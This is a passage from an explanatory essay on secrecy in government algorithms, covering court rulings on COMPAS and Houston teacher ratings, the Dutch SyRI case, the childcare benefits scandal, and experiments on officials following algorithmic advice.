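Governments buy many of their systems from companies, which may not want competitors to see how those systems work. Albania's interior ministry withheld details of a separate project, a network of AI-assisted surveillance cameras supplied by a company from the United Arab Emirates. The reason it gave Slow Media Albania was contractual confidentiality, though it said the contract wasn't a state secret.

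American courts have ruled differently on governments' use of secret formulas. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score from the COMPAS software when sentencing Eric Loomis, although neither of them could see how it weighed its inputs. The court stressed that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and it required warnings about the software's limits. A year later, a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers go to trial over a secret formula for rating their performance, because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The school district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

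Checking inputs can catch errors such as the claimant's savings being recorded as £4,000 instead of £400. But it can't reveal a mistake in the formula. If a program subtracted points where it should have added them, every score would be wrong even though the inputs were correct.

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right to information. This compromise seems sensible, since a judge can examine a formula without publishing it, although a judge would need expert help with a large neural network. A government can also avoid much of the problem by refusing to buy systems that it isn't allowed to explain.

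The other common objection is that people will game a system once they know how it works. The risk depends on what information the algorithm uses. If a fraud model gives extra scrutiny to claims submitted between midnight and 4 a.m., a fraudster who learns this can easily avoid it by submitting at noon. A rule that gives fewer points to households with more than £3,000 in savings is harder to evade, because a claimant would have to hide or spend the money, and the office can ask for bank statements. Personal Independence Payment has a public points table despite the risk that some people will tailor their answers to it.

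Bidders for a tender are supposed to respond to the published criteria. If the buyer gives 40% of the marks for price, bidders should know that and cut their prices accordingly. Secret criteria would favour anyone with a friend in the procurement office, who could learn them anyway. The risk of gaming is a better reason to hide the signs of fraud that investigators look for than to hide how an office decides who qualifies or wins.

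An office that uses a model to detect fraud can reveal a good deal about it without helping fraudsters. It could publish how often the model wrongly flags people, broken down by nationality and age, and let an independent auditor see the rest.

### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government lost a court case partly because it kept almost everything secret about System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined personal data from different public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including employment, housing, debts and benefits, and authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. They didn't tell people that SyRI had analysed their data. They also didn't publish the risk model or the indicators it used, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew.

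In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The campaigners who brought the case feared that SyRI used self-learning methods to build profiles, while the state described a simpler system. The state had not disclosed enough for the judges to tell who was right, or to assess whether the focus on poor areas led to discrimination.

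The court objected to SyRI's secrecy in combination with the amount of data it used and the lack of independent checks beforehand. The ruling didn't require governments to publish every fraud model. The court might have allowed a system that used less data, or that an outside body had reviewed, even if some of its indicators stayed secret.

The childcare benefits scandal did far more harm. Over several years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes how the authority had relied on an algorithm that used nationality as a predictor, and how officials' decisions then reflected discrimination against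 minorities.

Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines*, describes how the secrecy also affected officials. The algorithm gave applications a risk score, and an official manually reviewed those with the highest scores without being told why they were high. The review therefore could not uncover the use of nationality. Parents had even less information, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text.

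But much of the fault lay with people. Officials and courts applied the law so strictly that a small error could cost a family its whole benefit, and some of the fraud investigations began with officials' own suspicions about groups of parents. A readable algorithm would have exposed the use of nationality sooner, but parents would still have faced those repayment rules. The blacked-out files also show that an office can be as secretive about what its staff did as about its software.

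Officials who review an algorithm's advice might follow it too readily, or mainly when it confirms their prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested both possibilities in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 605 members of the public were no more likely to follow a doubtful prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, 904 people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the person concerned, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert.

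The researchers then ran the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare scandal became major news. The civil servants showed no such tendency to follow stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. But the researchers had no comparable group from before the scandal, so civil servants might have differed from the public all along. If the researchers are right, the civil servants became more careful only after the public learned what had gone wrong.
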